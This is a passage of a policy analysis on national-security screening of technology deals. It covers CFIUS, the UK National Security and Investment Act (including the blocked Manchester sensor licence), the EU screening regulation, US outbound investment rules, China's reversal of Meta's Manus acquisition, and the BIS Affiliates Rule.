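CFIUS has good reason to keep its reviews confidential, because companies give it designs and business plans, and explaining why officials distrust an investor could expose an intelligence source. In the Emcore case, however, confidentiality prevents outsiders from judging whether a forced sale was necessary. A supply guarantee, which CFIUS has used in other deals, might have dealt with the risk that HieFo would divert its chips. Access to know-how is harder to control when the owner runs the plant, but at least one of the founders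 already had much of that know-how from his years at Emcore, and a sale could not take it away. The Treasury could have explained why conditions would not work and still kept the source of its evidence secret.

A stricter system that refused the sale in 2024 might also have left the plant idle if no American buyer had come forward. Emcore had given up on the business before HieFo revived it.

The charge that politics decides cases rests mainly on Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel. In March 2024, during his re-election campaign and before CFIUS had finished its review, President Biden said that U.S. Steel should remain in American ownership. The committee failed to agree on a recommendation, and he blocked the purchase in January 2025. Trump, who had also opposed it as a candidate, ordered a new review and approved the deal that June with an agreement that gave the government a "golden share",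 which carries a veto over some company decisions. National security alone does not easily explain why the assessment of the risk from a close ally's company changed within six months.

It is also an unusual case, because presidents made only nine decisions on the 2,263 notices of 2016 to 2025, and career officials handle most of the rest without publicity. No public evidence suggests that politics decided the HieFo case, and the Cerebras delay of early 2025 seems more likely to have come from a shortage of appointed officials than from favour or punishment. But the fast track makes favouritism easier for future administrations, because officials will judge investors in advance and largely in private. Publishing the criteria for who counts as a known investor would reduce that risk without exposing any company's secrets.

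## A blocked university licence: screening in Britain and the European Union

On 20 July 2022 the British business secretary stopped the University of Manchester from licensing an image sensor to a company in Beijing. The company wanted permission to use the university's intellectual property, whereas HieFo had bought an American business and G42 had taken a stake in one. British law treats such a licence as an acquisition that a minister can block.

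The SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 sensors have a small processor beside each pixel, so they can analyse a scene without sending every picture to a separate computer. Taylor Wessing's *NSIA bites* (2022) calls the technology a "vision chip" for autonomous robots, both civilian and military. A university web page, quoted in Slaughter and May's *Two deals by Chinese companies blocked*, suggested uses in robotics, virtual reality, cars, toys and surveillance. The customer, Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, described itself as a supplier of 3D images and animation for residential, cultural and commercial projects, according to the China-Britain Business Council. The licence would have let the company develop, make and sell products based on the sensors.

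The UK government's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) states briefly that the technology had both civilian and military uses, that it could help build defence or technological capabilities, and that the risk would arise once the company received it. The concern is plausible, since a sensor that can track objects quickly would suit a drone, but much computer vision research raises the same concern. The notice does not allege that the company had military links or otherwise explain what was wrong with this customer.

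### How a licence becomes an acquisition

The minister acted under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which took effect in January 2022. This was the first deal the government had blocked under the Act (Pinsent Masons, 2022). A month later the government blocked a Hong Kong company's purchase of Pulsic, a Bristol firm that makes chip design software.

The Act covers assets as well as companies. Assets include land, equipment, and ideas or information with economic value, such as designs, source code and trade secrets. Under section 9(1), a person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right to use it, to use it more than before, or to direct how others use it. The licence would therefore have given the Beijing company control of the sensor technology under the Act, even though Manchester would still have owned it.

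A British minister can use this power to stop the transfer of a technology too new to be on an export control list. The disadvantage is that a university cannot look up beforehand whether a transfer will be stopped.

For companies, the duty to file depends on the size of the stake and the sector.

| What the buyer acquires | Must the buyer file before closing? | Can the government review it? |
|---|---|---|
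| More than 25 percent, more than 50 percent, or at least 75 percent of a company in a listed sector | Yes | Yes |
| The same stake in a company in another sector | No | Yes |
| A smaller stake that gives material influence over the company's policy | No | Yes |
| A licence, patent, machine or piece of land | No | Yes |

The percentages apply to shares or votes. A buyer in a listed sector must also file if it gains enough votes to pass or block any class of company resolution. The 17 listed sectors include AI, computing hardware (including processor design), quantum technology and advanced robotics. The AI sector covers work on AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, and for cyber security. According to Katten's *UK National Security and Investment Act*, the Act applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones and has no minimum deal value.

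After accepting a filing, the government has 30 working days to clear the deal or "call it in" for a full assessment. The assessment can take another 30 working days, plus 45 more if the case needs them:

30 + 30 + 45 = 105 working days, or 21 weeks

The clock stops while the government waits for information it has formally requested, and the parties can agree to a further extension.

If nobody files, the government can generally call in a deal up to five years after it closes, but no more than six months after the minister learns of it. The five-year limit does not apply if the buyer had a duty to file. The Act also covers some deals that closed before it took effect. In November 2022 the government used this power to order the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, which has a Chinese owner, to sell most of a Welsh chip plant it had bought in 2021.

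A buyer that closes a deal without compulsory approval faces up to five years in prison, or a fine of up to £10 million or 5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The deal is also legally void, so the buyer may not own the shares it paid for.

### Many filings and few orders

The British government received 1,324 filings in the year to March 2026, up from 1,143 the year before, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). That is nearly four times as many as CFIUS handled in 2025, although Britain's economy is much smaller. One reason is that the British duty to file applies wherever the buyer comes from, including Britain, whereas the American test for critical technology companies depends on whether the investor would need an export licence.

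Of the 1,324 filings, 1,135 were compulsory and 147 were voluntary. The other 42 were retrospective, from parties asking the government to validate deals they had closed without the required approval.

| Step, year to March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported deals that the government reviewed | 1,220 |
| Reported deals that it called in | 54 |
| Unreported deals that it called in | 6 |
| Final orders | 9 |
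| Deals that it blocked outright | 1 |

The first three figures come from Bristows' *NSIA report no 5* and the last two from Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026). The government cleared more than 95 percent of the reported deals without calling them in. Final orders fell from 17 the year before to nine, eight of which let the deal go ahead on conditions. Katten lists limits on transferring intellectual property or data among the usual conditions.

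The share of deals the government called in barely changed, from 4.5 to 4.4 percent, and nine orders are too few to establish a trend, so the figures give little support to Dechert's suggestion that the government may be becoming more selective. They are better evidence that the sectors where filing is compulsory are too broad, since most of the companies that file pose no risk that the government wants to act on.

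In March 2026, after a consultation, the government confirmed that it would tighten the definition of AI and add a new compulsory sector for water, as Mishcon de Reya's *National Security and Investment Act* (2026) reports. It will also revise the definitions for semiconductors, critical minerals and communications. The changes may make little difference to the workload, since Taylor Wessing (2026) cites a government estimate of between 10 fewer and 35 more filings a year. In August 2026 Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom Government publishes the Fifth Annual Report* (2026) still described the reforms as expected.

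### The European Union's move to compulsory screening

In the European Union (EU), national security is the responsibility of the member states, so each state decides which investments to allow. A 2019 regulation set up a system for them to consult each other. When one state screens an investment, the others can comment, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can issue an opinion. The state where the target company is based must give these views "due consideration" but can then reject them.

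The 2019 regulation did not require any state to screen investments. When it took effect, 14 states had no screening system, according to Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*. By early 2026, all 27 states except Cyprus had one, and Cyprus was about to follow. The regulation also did not cover purchases that foreign investors made through EU subsidiaries. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation on the screening of foreign investments in the Union* (2026) says that problematic investors had used states without screening as a "gateway" to the rest of the single market.

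The new regulation closes both gaps. The European Parliament approved it in May 2026 by 508 votes to 64, with 90 abstentions, and the member states' governments approved it in June. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation*, it entered into force on 16 July 2026. Most of its provisions apply from 17 January 2028, and the 2019 regulation remains in use until then.

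Every EU member state will have to screen foreign investments and, in certain sectors, require approval before a deal closes. The semiconductor activities covered include chip design, design software, fabrication, packaging, chipmaking machines and chip materials. Companies that only do research in these areas are also covered.

The AI category is much narrower. It covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, if they are suitable for developing space or defence applications or if they pose "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act. It also covers systems based on such models. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American AI Diffusion Rule.

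Britain defines its AI sector by what the AI does, while the EU relies mainly on the type of model. If a start-up builds a small model from scratch to track people on camera, a foreign buyer would have to file in Britain but might not have to in an EU country, unless that country's own law goes further. But the EU list automatically covers a company that makes ordinary power chips.

A licence like Manchester's also appears to fall outside the EU regulation. The European Union defines a foreign investment as one in which the investor provides capital to a company and gains effective participation in its management or control. A licensee that pays for a design but has no say in running the licensor does not meet that definition. EU export controls could still stop the transfer, but only if they covered the technology or its intended use.

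### One chip designer in three countries

Suppose that in March 2028 a company controlled by the Emirati government agrees to buy 100% of a French firm that designs AI processors. The firm has subsidiaries in Germany and Britain, and engineers in all three countries work on the same chip.

| Authority | What it can do | Can it stop the deal? |
|---|---|---|
| France | Approve, set conditions or prohibit | Yes, for the French company |
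| Germany | Approve, set conditions or prohibit | Yes, for the German subsidiary |
| Britain | Approve, set conditions or prohibit | Yes, for the British subsidiary |
| European Commission | Give an opinion and propose conditions | No |
| Another EU state, such as the Netherlands | Comment | No |

The buyer has to file in all three countries because the purchase exceeds the British thresholds and chip design is on both lists. The EU duty to screen applies to companies established under a member state's law, so the regulation would not by itself require a German review if the German office were only a branch of the French company.

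France and Germany must tell the other member states and the Commission about the deal within 15 days, because a foreign government controls the buyer. Other states then have 20 days to comment and the Commission has 30 to give an opinion. If nobody asks for more information, the consultation can therefore last until day 45:

15 + 30 = 45 days

The initial review in each country has the same limit. If the Commission requests more information, it has another 25 days after receiving the information, and France and Germany normally cannot decide until that period ends.

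The buyer must also "endeavour" to file in France and Germany on the same day. Noerr's *European Parliament votes on new FDI Screening Regulation* describes same-day filing as a requirement, but the wording requires only an effort. Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation Reaches the Finish Line* predicts that the new rules will make it harder for buyers to stagger their filings.

The simplest conflict arises if France and Germany approve the deal and Britain blocks it. The buyer could leave out the British subsidiary, but it would lose engineers who had designed part of the chip. It might also need a licence to keep using their work, and the British government could review that licence as a separate acquisition.

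Two countries' conditions can also conflict, so that the company cannot fully comply with both. France might require the company to keep the complete design files in France, while Britain might forbid it from sending the British team's files abroad. France and Germany might each demand priority for their own customers during a shortage.

France and Germany must try to align their timing and, where appropriate, discuss whether their decisions are compatible. If they still disagree, nobody can overrule them, and A&O Shearman, in *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul*, expects substantial national differences to remain. Britain is outside this system. The regulation allows member states to cooperate with non-EU governments but does not require it, and French officials may need consent under its confidentiality rules before sharing what they learned through the EU system.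 The company's lawyers may be the first to notice that the conditions conflict.

Even if all three countries approved a Chinese buyer, the foundry rules of November 2026 might still require TSMC to get an American licence to ship the designer's processors.

### Universities, spin-outs and research partners

For British universities, the main concerns are uncertainty and delay. The government could review many licences and research contracts because they give a partner the right to use an idea. A university that does not file accepts the risk that a minister will intervene later. If it files, it may wait six weeks for even a routine clearance, and the partner may go elsewhere.

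The government's main reply is that universities never have to notify it of a licence or other transfer of assets. Its policy statement under the Act says that it expects to call in asset deals rarely, and much less often than company acquisitions. It has also published guidance for universities, and a government advice team helps them assess the security risks of foreign partnerships. These measures help with ordinary projects, but the advice does not clear a deal, so a university granting a valuable licence for a new sensor still has good reason to notify the government.

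Spin-outs, the companies that universities create to commercialise their research, are more likely to face compulsory filing. If a Manchester spin-out develops AI for tracking objects, for example, an American fund must file if it takes more than 25 percent of the company. The narrower AI definition is partly a response to complaints about such low-risk filings, but the government's estimate suggests it will bring little relief.

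The EU regulation could also affect spin-outs before they have a product, because research alone is enough in the listed fields. A state must inform the other states and the Commission if it opens an in-depth investigation into an investment in a spin-out that takes part in Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. A young company with EU research money may therefore face more official scrutiny than a privately funded one. The regulation does not cover purely financial investments, where the investor does not intend to influence the company, or research partnerships in which nobody invests in a company.

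The Manchester order also affected the university's own work. In January 2023 the UK government changed it to clarify the university's obligations regarding its employees, according to its *Publication of notice of final order variation* (2023). The change also let the university share the technology in certain circumstances if the minister agreed. This suggests the original order left some doubt about what researchers could do with technology they had developed themselves. The ban on the licence to the Beijing company stayed in place.

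## Meta and Manus: American limits on outbound investment and China's review

On 27 April 2026 the Chinese government ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook, to undo its purchase of Manus, because it worried that a Chinese company's technology would go to an American one. Manus makes an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with many steps, such as researching a market and writing a report, without a person directing each one. The company had Chinese founders but had moved to Singapore in 2025. That year the US Treasury had looked into Manus because an American fund had invested in it, and the US government worried that the money would help a Chinese company.

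### From Beijing to Singapore

Manus began at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in April 2022. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, reports that the Singaporean company Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd. appeared around 2023 and that Manus released its agent in March 2025. Within weeks, the Californian venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment, and one of its partners joined the board.

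In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. It laid off staff in China, where it had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By December it reported more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue and 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed a price, and press estimates range from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) dates the closing to December 2025, while The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* dates it to early 2026. Either way, Meta already owned Manus when China made its decision.

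### The American rules in force

Benchmark invested a few months after the Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program took effect on 2 January 2025. The programme applies to "US persons". Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) lists these as American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organised under American law, their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. A US person must also report certain deals by foreign companies it controls and take all reasonable steps to prevent others.

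The target must have a link to China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong and Macau, and must work in chips, quantum technology or AI. A company has this link if its headquarters or main place of business is in China, it is organised under Chinese law, or Chinese persons own at least half of it. A holding company elsewhere can also qualify if more than half of its revenue, income or spending is attributable to such companies.

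The American outbound investment programme covers purchases of shares, joint ventures, new plants and some loans and fund investments. The Treasury bans some of these deals, and for others the investor only has to file a notice within 30 days of closing.

For AI, the line between a ban and a notice depends on what the company intends its system to do and how much computing it used for training. The main threshold for a ban is 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The threshold for a notice is a hundred times lower, at 10^23. At an H100's full 8-bit speed, 100 of these chips running constantly would reach the lower threshold in:

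10^23 ÷ (100 × 1.979 × 10^15) = about 505,000 seconds, or 5.8 days

The chip rules ban investment in companies that design advanced AI chips or manufacture several kinds of advanced chips. Investments involving ordinary chips require only a notice. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) notes that nearly all covered deals in quantum computing are banned.

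The Treasury received about 100 notices in the programme's first 21 months, according to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). It imposed its first penalty, of $200,000, in July 2026 on Amidi, the American parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play. A Chinese fund that Amidi controlled had put about $92,478 into Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots, and Amidi had not filed a notice.

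The Treasury did not say why the deal was notifiable. Legal 500's *Treasury’s First Outbound Investment Penalty* (2026) suggests that it fell under a category for AI that controls robotic systems, which fits Noematrix's business. The Treasury found the deal through its own monitoring, so investors cannot assume that a small investment through a foreign fund will go undetected.

### The new law and the October 2026 proposal

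The programme began under a 2023 order by President Biden, and the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act put it into statute on 18 December 2025. The Act lists supercomputing and hypersonic systems as separate sectors, alongside chips, quantum technology and AI. It extends coverage to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, whose government no longer exists. It also requires the Treasury to set up a programme to find deals that investors failed to report.

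The Treasury published its proposed rules on 22 October 2026, with comments due by 7 December. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* gives 13 March 2027 as the statutory deadline for a final version. The 2025 rules apply until a final rule takes effect.

In the biggest change for AI, the Treasury would drop the computing thresholds and ban investment in any covered company that develops an AI system. It now thinks no single threshold can reliably identify advanced models. The draft uses the term "super intelligence" instead of AI, following a September 2026 executive order, but Dechert stresses that the definition extends far beyond the most capable models. It includes applications, robots and the software that turns a model into an agent.

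| What the Chinese company does | In force since January 2025 | Proposed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trains an AI model with more than 10^25 operations | Ban | Ban |
| Trains a model mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^24 operations | Ban | Ban |
| Intends its AI for military use or mass surveillance | Ban | Ban |
| Trains any other model with more than 10^23 operations | Notice | Ban |
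| Intends its AI to control robots | Notice | Ban |
| Develops a smaller AI system for ordinary uses | No restriction | Ban |
| Designs advanced AI chips | Ban | Ban |
| Makes ordinary chips | Notice | Notice |
| Builds quantum computers | Ban | Ban |
| Uses engineered cells to make medicines | No restriction | Ban |

A notifiable deal is banned if the target is on certain American lists. The proposal would add the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, and would count the target's affiliates too. It would also ban investment in makers of high-bandwidth memory that exceeds BIS's export threshold.

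Exempt investments would still include publicly traded shares and passive investors' commitments of up to $2 million to foreign funds, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). A new exemption for deals of up to $50,000 would apply only to the duty to file a notice. It would not have covered Amidi's investment, which was larger and would have fallen under the ban.

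Companies could also ask the Treasury whether a signed deal is banned, but the Treasury would not have to reply, and any answer would not bind it. This is a serious weakness because the rule defines AI development so broadly. The ban may cover a Chinese software company that adds new abilities to a purchased chatbot and sells the result, though it probably doesn't cover a Chinese hospital that uses the same chatbot for its own paperwork.

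### Benchmark's investment under both versions

Benchmark is clearly a US person. The harder questions are whether Manus was Chinese in the spring of 2025 and whether it developed AI as the rules define it.

According to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital's ties to Chinese startup Manus AI*, Benchmark's lawyers had classed Manus as a "wrapper", a company that builds products on other companies' models. They had also concluded that it was not based in China, because its parent was a Cayman Islands company and its employees worked in four countries.

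Under the rules in force, the argument about wrappers is fairly strong. If Manus did not train a model, it is hard to argue that it exceeded a training threshold, and a general-purpose agent is not obviously intended for a listed use such as controlling robots. The argument about location is weaker. Benchmark invested before the headquarters moved, and if the managers were still running the company from Beijing, having a parent in the Cayman Islands would not have put it outside the programme.

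Both of the lawyers' arguments would probably fail under the proposal. Adding agent software to someone else's model can count as development. The Treasury would also consider where a company's main business activities take place, regardless of where it is formally headquartered. Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury probably wrote this with Manus in mind. Benchmark's $75 million deal, which may not have required even a notice in 2025, would be illegal.

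Moving to Singapore might not change that result. The proposal covers any company whose management a Chinese citizen can direct, "whether through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise". A company that a Chinese founder runs from Singapore could therefore fall under the American ban.

Meta's purchase differs because both versions exempt an American buyer that acquires the entire Chinese interest in a company, so that the company no longer counts as Chinese. A fund could therefore be barred from buying a tenth of a company that Meta was free to buy outright. The distinction makes sense if the aim is to deny China the benefit, but it also encourages the kind of sale that China stopped.

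The Treasury has not announced the result of its inquiry into Benchmark. The Treasury's first penalty was in the Amidi case, so it cannot have fined Benchmark before then.

### China's review

China reviews foreign investment under measures that took effect in January 2021. The National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main planning agency, runs the process jointly with the commerce ministry. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou 2026) explains that a foreign investor must file before gaining control of a business in certain sectors, including important information technology and "key technologies".

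Control can mean a majority of the shares. It can also mean enough influence over a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology, so a minority investor may need to file. The review has up to three stages:

15 + 30 + 60 = 105 business days

That is the same total as in Britain, although the Chinese authorities can extend the last stage in special circumstances. They can clear a deal, impose conditions on it or prohibit it. If the parties have already closed the deal, the authorities can order them to restore the position that existed before it.

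On 8 January 2026, ten days after Manus announced the sale, the commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export control, technology transfer, outbound investment, data and cross-border acquisitions. Meta maintained that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

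The decision of 27 April rested only on the security review. In a one-line statement quoted in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026), the planning agency prohibited the foreign investment and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. It gave no reasons. Chinese law allows neither appeals nor lawsuits against such decisions, whereas a company ordered to sell by the American president can at least challenge the fairness of the procedure.

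Chambers argues that the parties probably had a chance to explain themselves or offer conditions, because the 2021 measures provide for both. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has published a record of such talks. The larger problem is that other companies cannot tell from one sentence which facts about Manus were decisive.

### What tied Manus to China

Formally, Meta, an American company, had bought Manus, a Singaporean one. China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment inside China, including investment that foreigners make "indirectly". The Chinese authorities appear to have relied on that word to treat Meta's purchase as an indirect investment in a Chinese business.

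The official decision refers to the Manus "project", without mentioning shares in any company. Chambers infers that officials looked past the separate legal entities to a single technology project that had started in China and continued in Singapore. The known links are these:

- Engineers at the Beijing company developed the early version of the product.
- The founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28 percent of the Beijing company in early 2025.
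- The core team worked in China until the middle of that year.

Zhou adds Manus's technical talent and the data it had accumulated. He sees the case as a warning that a company cannot escape review by moving its holding company and cutting its Chinese staff. His account of the government's motives is plausible, but it is an inference.

Accounts differ on how much of the business was left in China by December 2025. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* cites a newspaper report that development teams were still in Beijing and Wuhan when Meta bought the company. Manus said that month that its employees were in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and other accounts say it closed its Chinese operations. The Chinese government had an ordinary territorial claim over part of the business if teams were still in China; otherwise, it was relying mostly on where the technology came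 from and who had made it.

That second claim resembles the one behind the American FDP rules, and is open to the objection Europeans raised in 1982, that technology has no nationality. A company's origins are an even looser connection to a country than a machine on a production line, because no later change can remove them. China has not said how many years abroad, or how much foreign engineering, would make a company no longer Chinese.

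China had one advantage that the United States had lacked in the pipeline dispute, because Manus's founders were Chinese citizens. Their citizenship was a much stronger basis for giving them orders than for cancelling a sale between two foreign companies. In practice the difference hardly mattered, since the founders and several of the original investors had strong reasons to cooperate with Beijing.

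### Technology exports and travel

China also has a catalogue of technologies that it either bans from transfer abroad or allows to be transferred only with a licence. The catalogue covers transfers through investment as well as ordinary sales. In 2020, while the United States was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added the technology behind personalised recommendations to the catalogue.

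Zhou suggests that selling Manus's algorithms and system design may have required approval under these rules. The catalogue gives that view limited support. Chambers notes that its entry on speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI interfaces covers only technology designed for Chinese or for the languages of China's minorities. The commerce ministry listed technology exports among the issues it would examine but never announced a violation.

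If Manus did export controlled technology, it probably did so when it moved its code and engineers to Singapore in mid-2025, and Meta's purchase half a year later was a transfer between companies already outside China. The security review avoided this timing problem because officials did not have to identify which software had left China or when.

Part of what Meta was buying was the knowledge of Manus's staff, which an export catalogue cannot keep in the country. In March 2026, Chinese authorities stopped two co-founders from leaving, according to The Decoder. The Wall Street Journal described the instruction as guidance rather than a formal exit ban, and the commerce ministry said in April that it was unaware of the matter. The founders had strong reason to comply in either case. *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳*, a December 2026 article in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, reports that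 the authorities have since lifted the restrictions.

IBTimes UK relays a report that, since the Manus case began, the Chinese government has required Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance to get approval before accepting American capital. Officials may also stop approving foreign listings by companies that operate in China through an offshore parent, a common structure for Chinese start-ups. These limits would restrict two common ways for founders to raise foreign money, in addition to the sale to a foreign buyer that Manus attempted.

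A deal may be easier to rescue if its Chinese operations can be separated from the rest. China recently blocked the Japanese company SoftBank from buying the robotics business of ABB, a Swiss company, for $5.4 billion, because the purchase included operations in China. Lianhe Zaobao reports that the two companies are considering leaving those operations out of the deal. Meta did not have that option because China objected to the product itself.

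### Undoing the purchase

By April 2026 Meta had built Manus's technology into some of its products. In June it cut off Manus's access to Meta's internal data and told its staff not to start new projects with Manus's tools, according to press reports cited in Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026).

That month, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that early investors planned to pay about $2 billion for the company. On 11 August, Manus told users that it was returning to independence and would delete data some of them had created since the day of the acquisition. Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported the next day that Tencent and other original shareholders had bought Manus back from Meta.

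Manus has operated independently since 1 September. In October its parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and The Standard's *Manus raises more than US$500 million after Meta exit* lists Tencent, Sequoia China and ZhenFund among the other investors. In early December the company was still in Singapore, where it had just over a hundred employees, and was hiring in Beijing to build a product for the Chinese market.

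China therefore reversed the change of ownership and got some of the development work back, but it is much less clear that it recovered the technology. Meta's engineers had months to study the product, and Manus has not disclosed how the two companies divided the intellectual property, according to *拓陸市場？Manus創始人肖弘在北京成立新公司 全資持股主營AI軟體*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The order may have mattered more as a warning. A person briefed on the government's thinking told the Financial Times that it was meant to stop similar deals and build leverage before a meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump. A founder who wants to sell to an American company now has reason to set up outside China from the start.

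### Money and know-how

China has plenty of capital, so the case for American outbound controls depends mainly on the help investors provide along with money. The 2023 executive order refers to "intangible benefits" that help companies succeed. A venture capital firm may recruit managers, introduce customers and advise on strategy, and its name may attract other investors. Benchmark's partner on the Manus board was in a position to do all of this.

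This is why the Treasury exempts most passive investments. An American who buys shares in a Chinese company on a stock exchange gives it no advice. The exemption no longer applies if the investor gets rights, such as a board seat, that go beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders.

One objection is that other investors can replace the Americans, and Manus's new funding supports it. Within weeks of regaining independence, the company raised several times as much as it had in Benchmark's round, and no American fund is among the named investors. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, grew with money from its founder's hedge fund.

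Neither example is conclusive. Manus raised the money after it had a successful product and a reported $2 billion price, and American backing may have helped it get that far. A start-up with only an idea has fewer choices. But experienced Chinese investors can also recruit managers and find customers, so American investors' know-how may be replaceable too, at least inside China. American investors are probably hardest to replace for a company that wants customers and staff in the United States.

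The argument about know-how also overlooks the possibility that a ban could keep companies in China that would otherwise leave. Benchmark invested in Manus shortbefore the company moved its team out of China and sold itself to an American company. The investment may not have caused the move, but a fund that expects to sell to an American buyer has reason to encourage a company to leave China. Under the proposed rules, Benchmark could not have invested, and Manus might have stayed in Beijing with Chinese shareholders.

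There is a good case for banning investment in the largest model developers and in companies that work with the Chinese military, even if a ban slows them only slightly. The proposal also covers every other AI application, which is much harder to justify. An American investor in a Chinese translation app brings the same contacts and advice, but poses little danger to American security. The computing thresholds were a crude way to separate such cases from more dangerous ones, and may have been out of date. The Treasury could have lowered them, or kept requiring investors to report smaller deals so that it would at least know where American money was going.

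### Allied governments

China loses little if European or Japanese funds replace American ones. Etching machines pose a similar problem, but capital has many more suppliers, and they can move it much faster.

Allied governments have mostly been cautious about restricting outbound investment. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed that such measures could be important alongside export controls, but did not commit to any. In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that EU member states review their investors' foreign deals since 2021 in chips, AI and quantum technology, and report on the risks by mid-2026. The recommendation created no new power to block deals.

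Britain has no separate outbound programme, but its 2021 Act can cover some outbound deals, because a British company that puts its designs into a foreign joint venture gives somebody else the right to use them. Taiwan is much stricter and has long required its companies to get approval before they invest in China, with special limits on chip plants.

European governments have practical reasons to be cautious about restricting outbound investment. They first need evidence that their investors are passing on important know-how, and until recently few of them collected any. They also have less venture capital in Chinese AI to restrict than the United States had.

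The proposed American rules would affect some companies in allied countries anyway. An American executive at a European fund already has to stay out of decisions on deals that the rules would forbid a US person to make. Under the proposal, the executive would also have to report any notifiable deal they direct. To step aside from a deal, the executive would have to avoid recommending it or negotiating its terms, as well as voting on it.

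Rhodium Group expects the United States to press its trading partners to adopt similar restrictions, partly because American drug companies would otherwise lose access to Chinese research that European competitors could still finance. The United States could use the investment screening provisions in its recent trade agreements. But the Treasury has no equivalent of the exemption that BIS offered to countries that matched its controls on exports to Russia. The outbound rules already don't apply to a French fund with no American staff or owners, so the fund would not benefit from an exemption.

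## Nexperia and the American rule on companies owned by listed parties

The American outbound investment rules can treat a company as Chinese if Chinese persons own at least half of it. On 29 September 2025 BIS added a similar test to export law. Under its Affiliates Rule, a foreign company takes on the Entity List restrictions of its listed owners if those owners together hold 50 percent or more of it, even if the company is not on the list.

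The rule affected Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by Wingtech, a Chinese company on the US Entity List. A day after the rule was issued, the Dutch government took emergency powers over Nexperia's decisions. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and some car factories had to halt production. BIS suspended the rule after six weeks, but Wingtech and Nexperia were still fighting in Dutch and Chinese courts in late 2026.

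### Adding up the stakes

Before the rule, an Entity List entry covered a listed company and its branches in the same country, but not a legally separate subsidiary. A listed company could set up a new subsidiary and buy through it until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed that one too. *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (BIS, 2025) presents the ownership test as a way to avoid having to list each new subsidiary. The test also applies to companies owned by parties on a separate list of military end users and by some parties under Treasury sanctions. It does not apply to American companies, whoever owns them.

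Suppose two listed companies own 30 percent and 20 percent of a Malaysian electronics distributor:

30 + 20 = 50 percent

That is enough to bring the distributor under the rule, although neither owner has a majority. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest ones apply to the distributor, even if they come from the smaller shareholder. The FDP rules that apply to a marked owner also apply to the distributor. If the 20 percent owner is Huawei, which has the footnote 1 mark, a Taiwanese factory could need an American licence to sell the distributor a washing-machine controller.

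The restriction also passes down a chain of ownership. Suppose a listed company owns 50 percent of a Singaporean holding company, which owns 50 percent of a factory in Vietnam. The listed company's economic share of the factory is:

0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25, or 25 percent

The factory is still covered. The holding company is restricted because of its owner, so its whole 50 percent stake in the factory counts. A small change in ownership at the top of the chain can reverse this result.

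| Ownership | Listed owners' economic share | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Listed companies own 30 and 20 percent of a distributor | 50 percent | Yes |
| A listed company owns 50 percent of a holding company, which owns 50 percent of a factory | 25 percent | Yes |
| A listed company owns 49 percent of a holding company, which owns all of a factory | 49 percent | No |

### When the owner's share is unknown

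An exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a customer must find out how much. If it cannot, it has to get a licence or find a licence exception before shipping. BIS calls this Red Flag 29. If BIS finds during its review of a licence application that the listed party's share is below half, it returns the application and says that no licence is needed.

BIS can also penalise an exporter for selling to a covered company without knowing who owns it. The exporter's knowledge affects only the size of the penalty. Checking names against the government's screening list is therefore no longer enough. BIS expected 245 more licence applications a year, which seems low for a rule that applies to every exporter's foreign customers, though many exporters might drop doubtful customers instead of applying.

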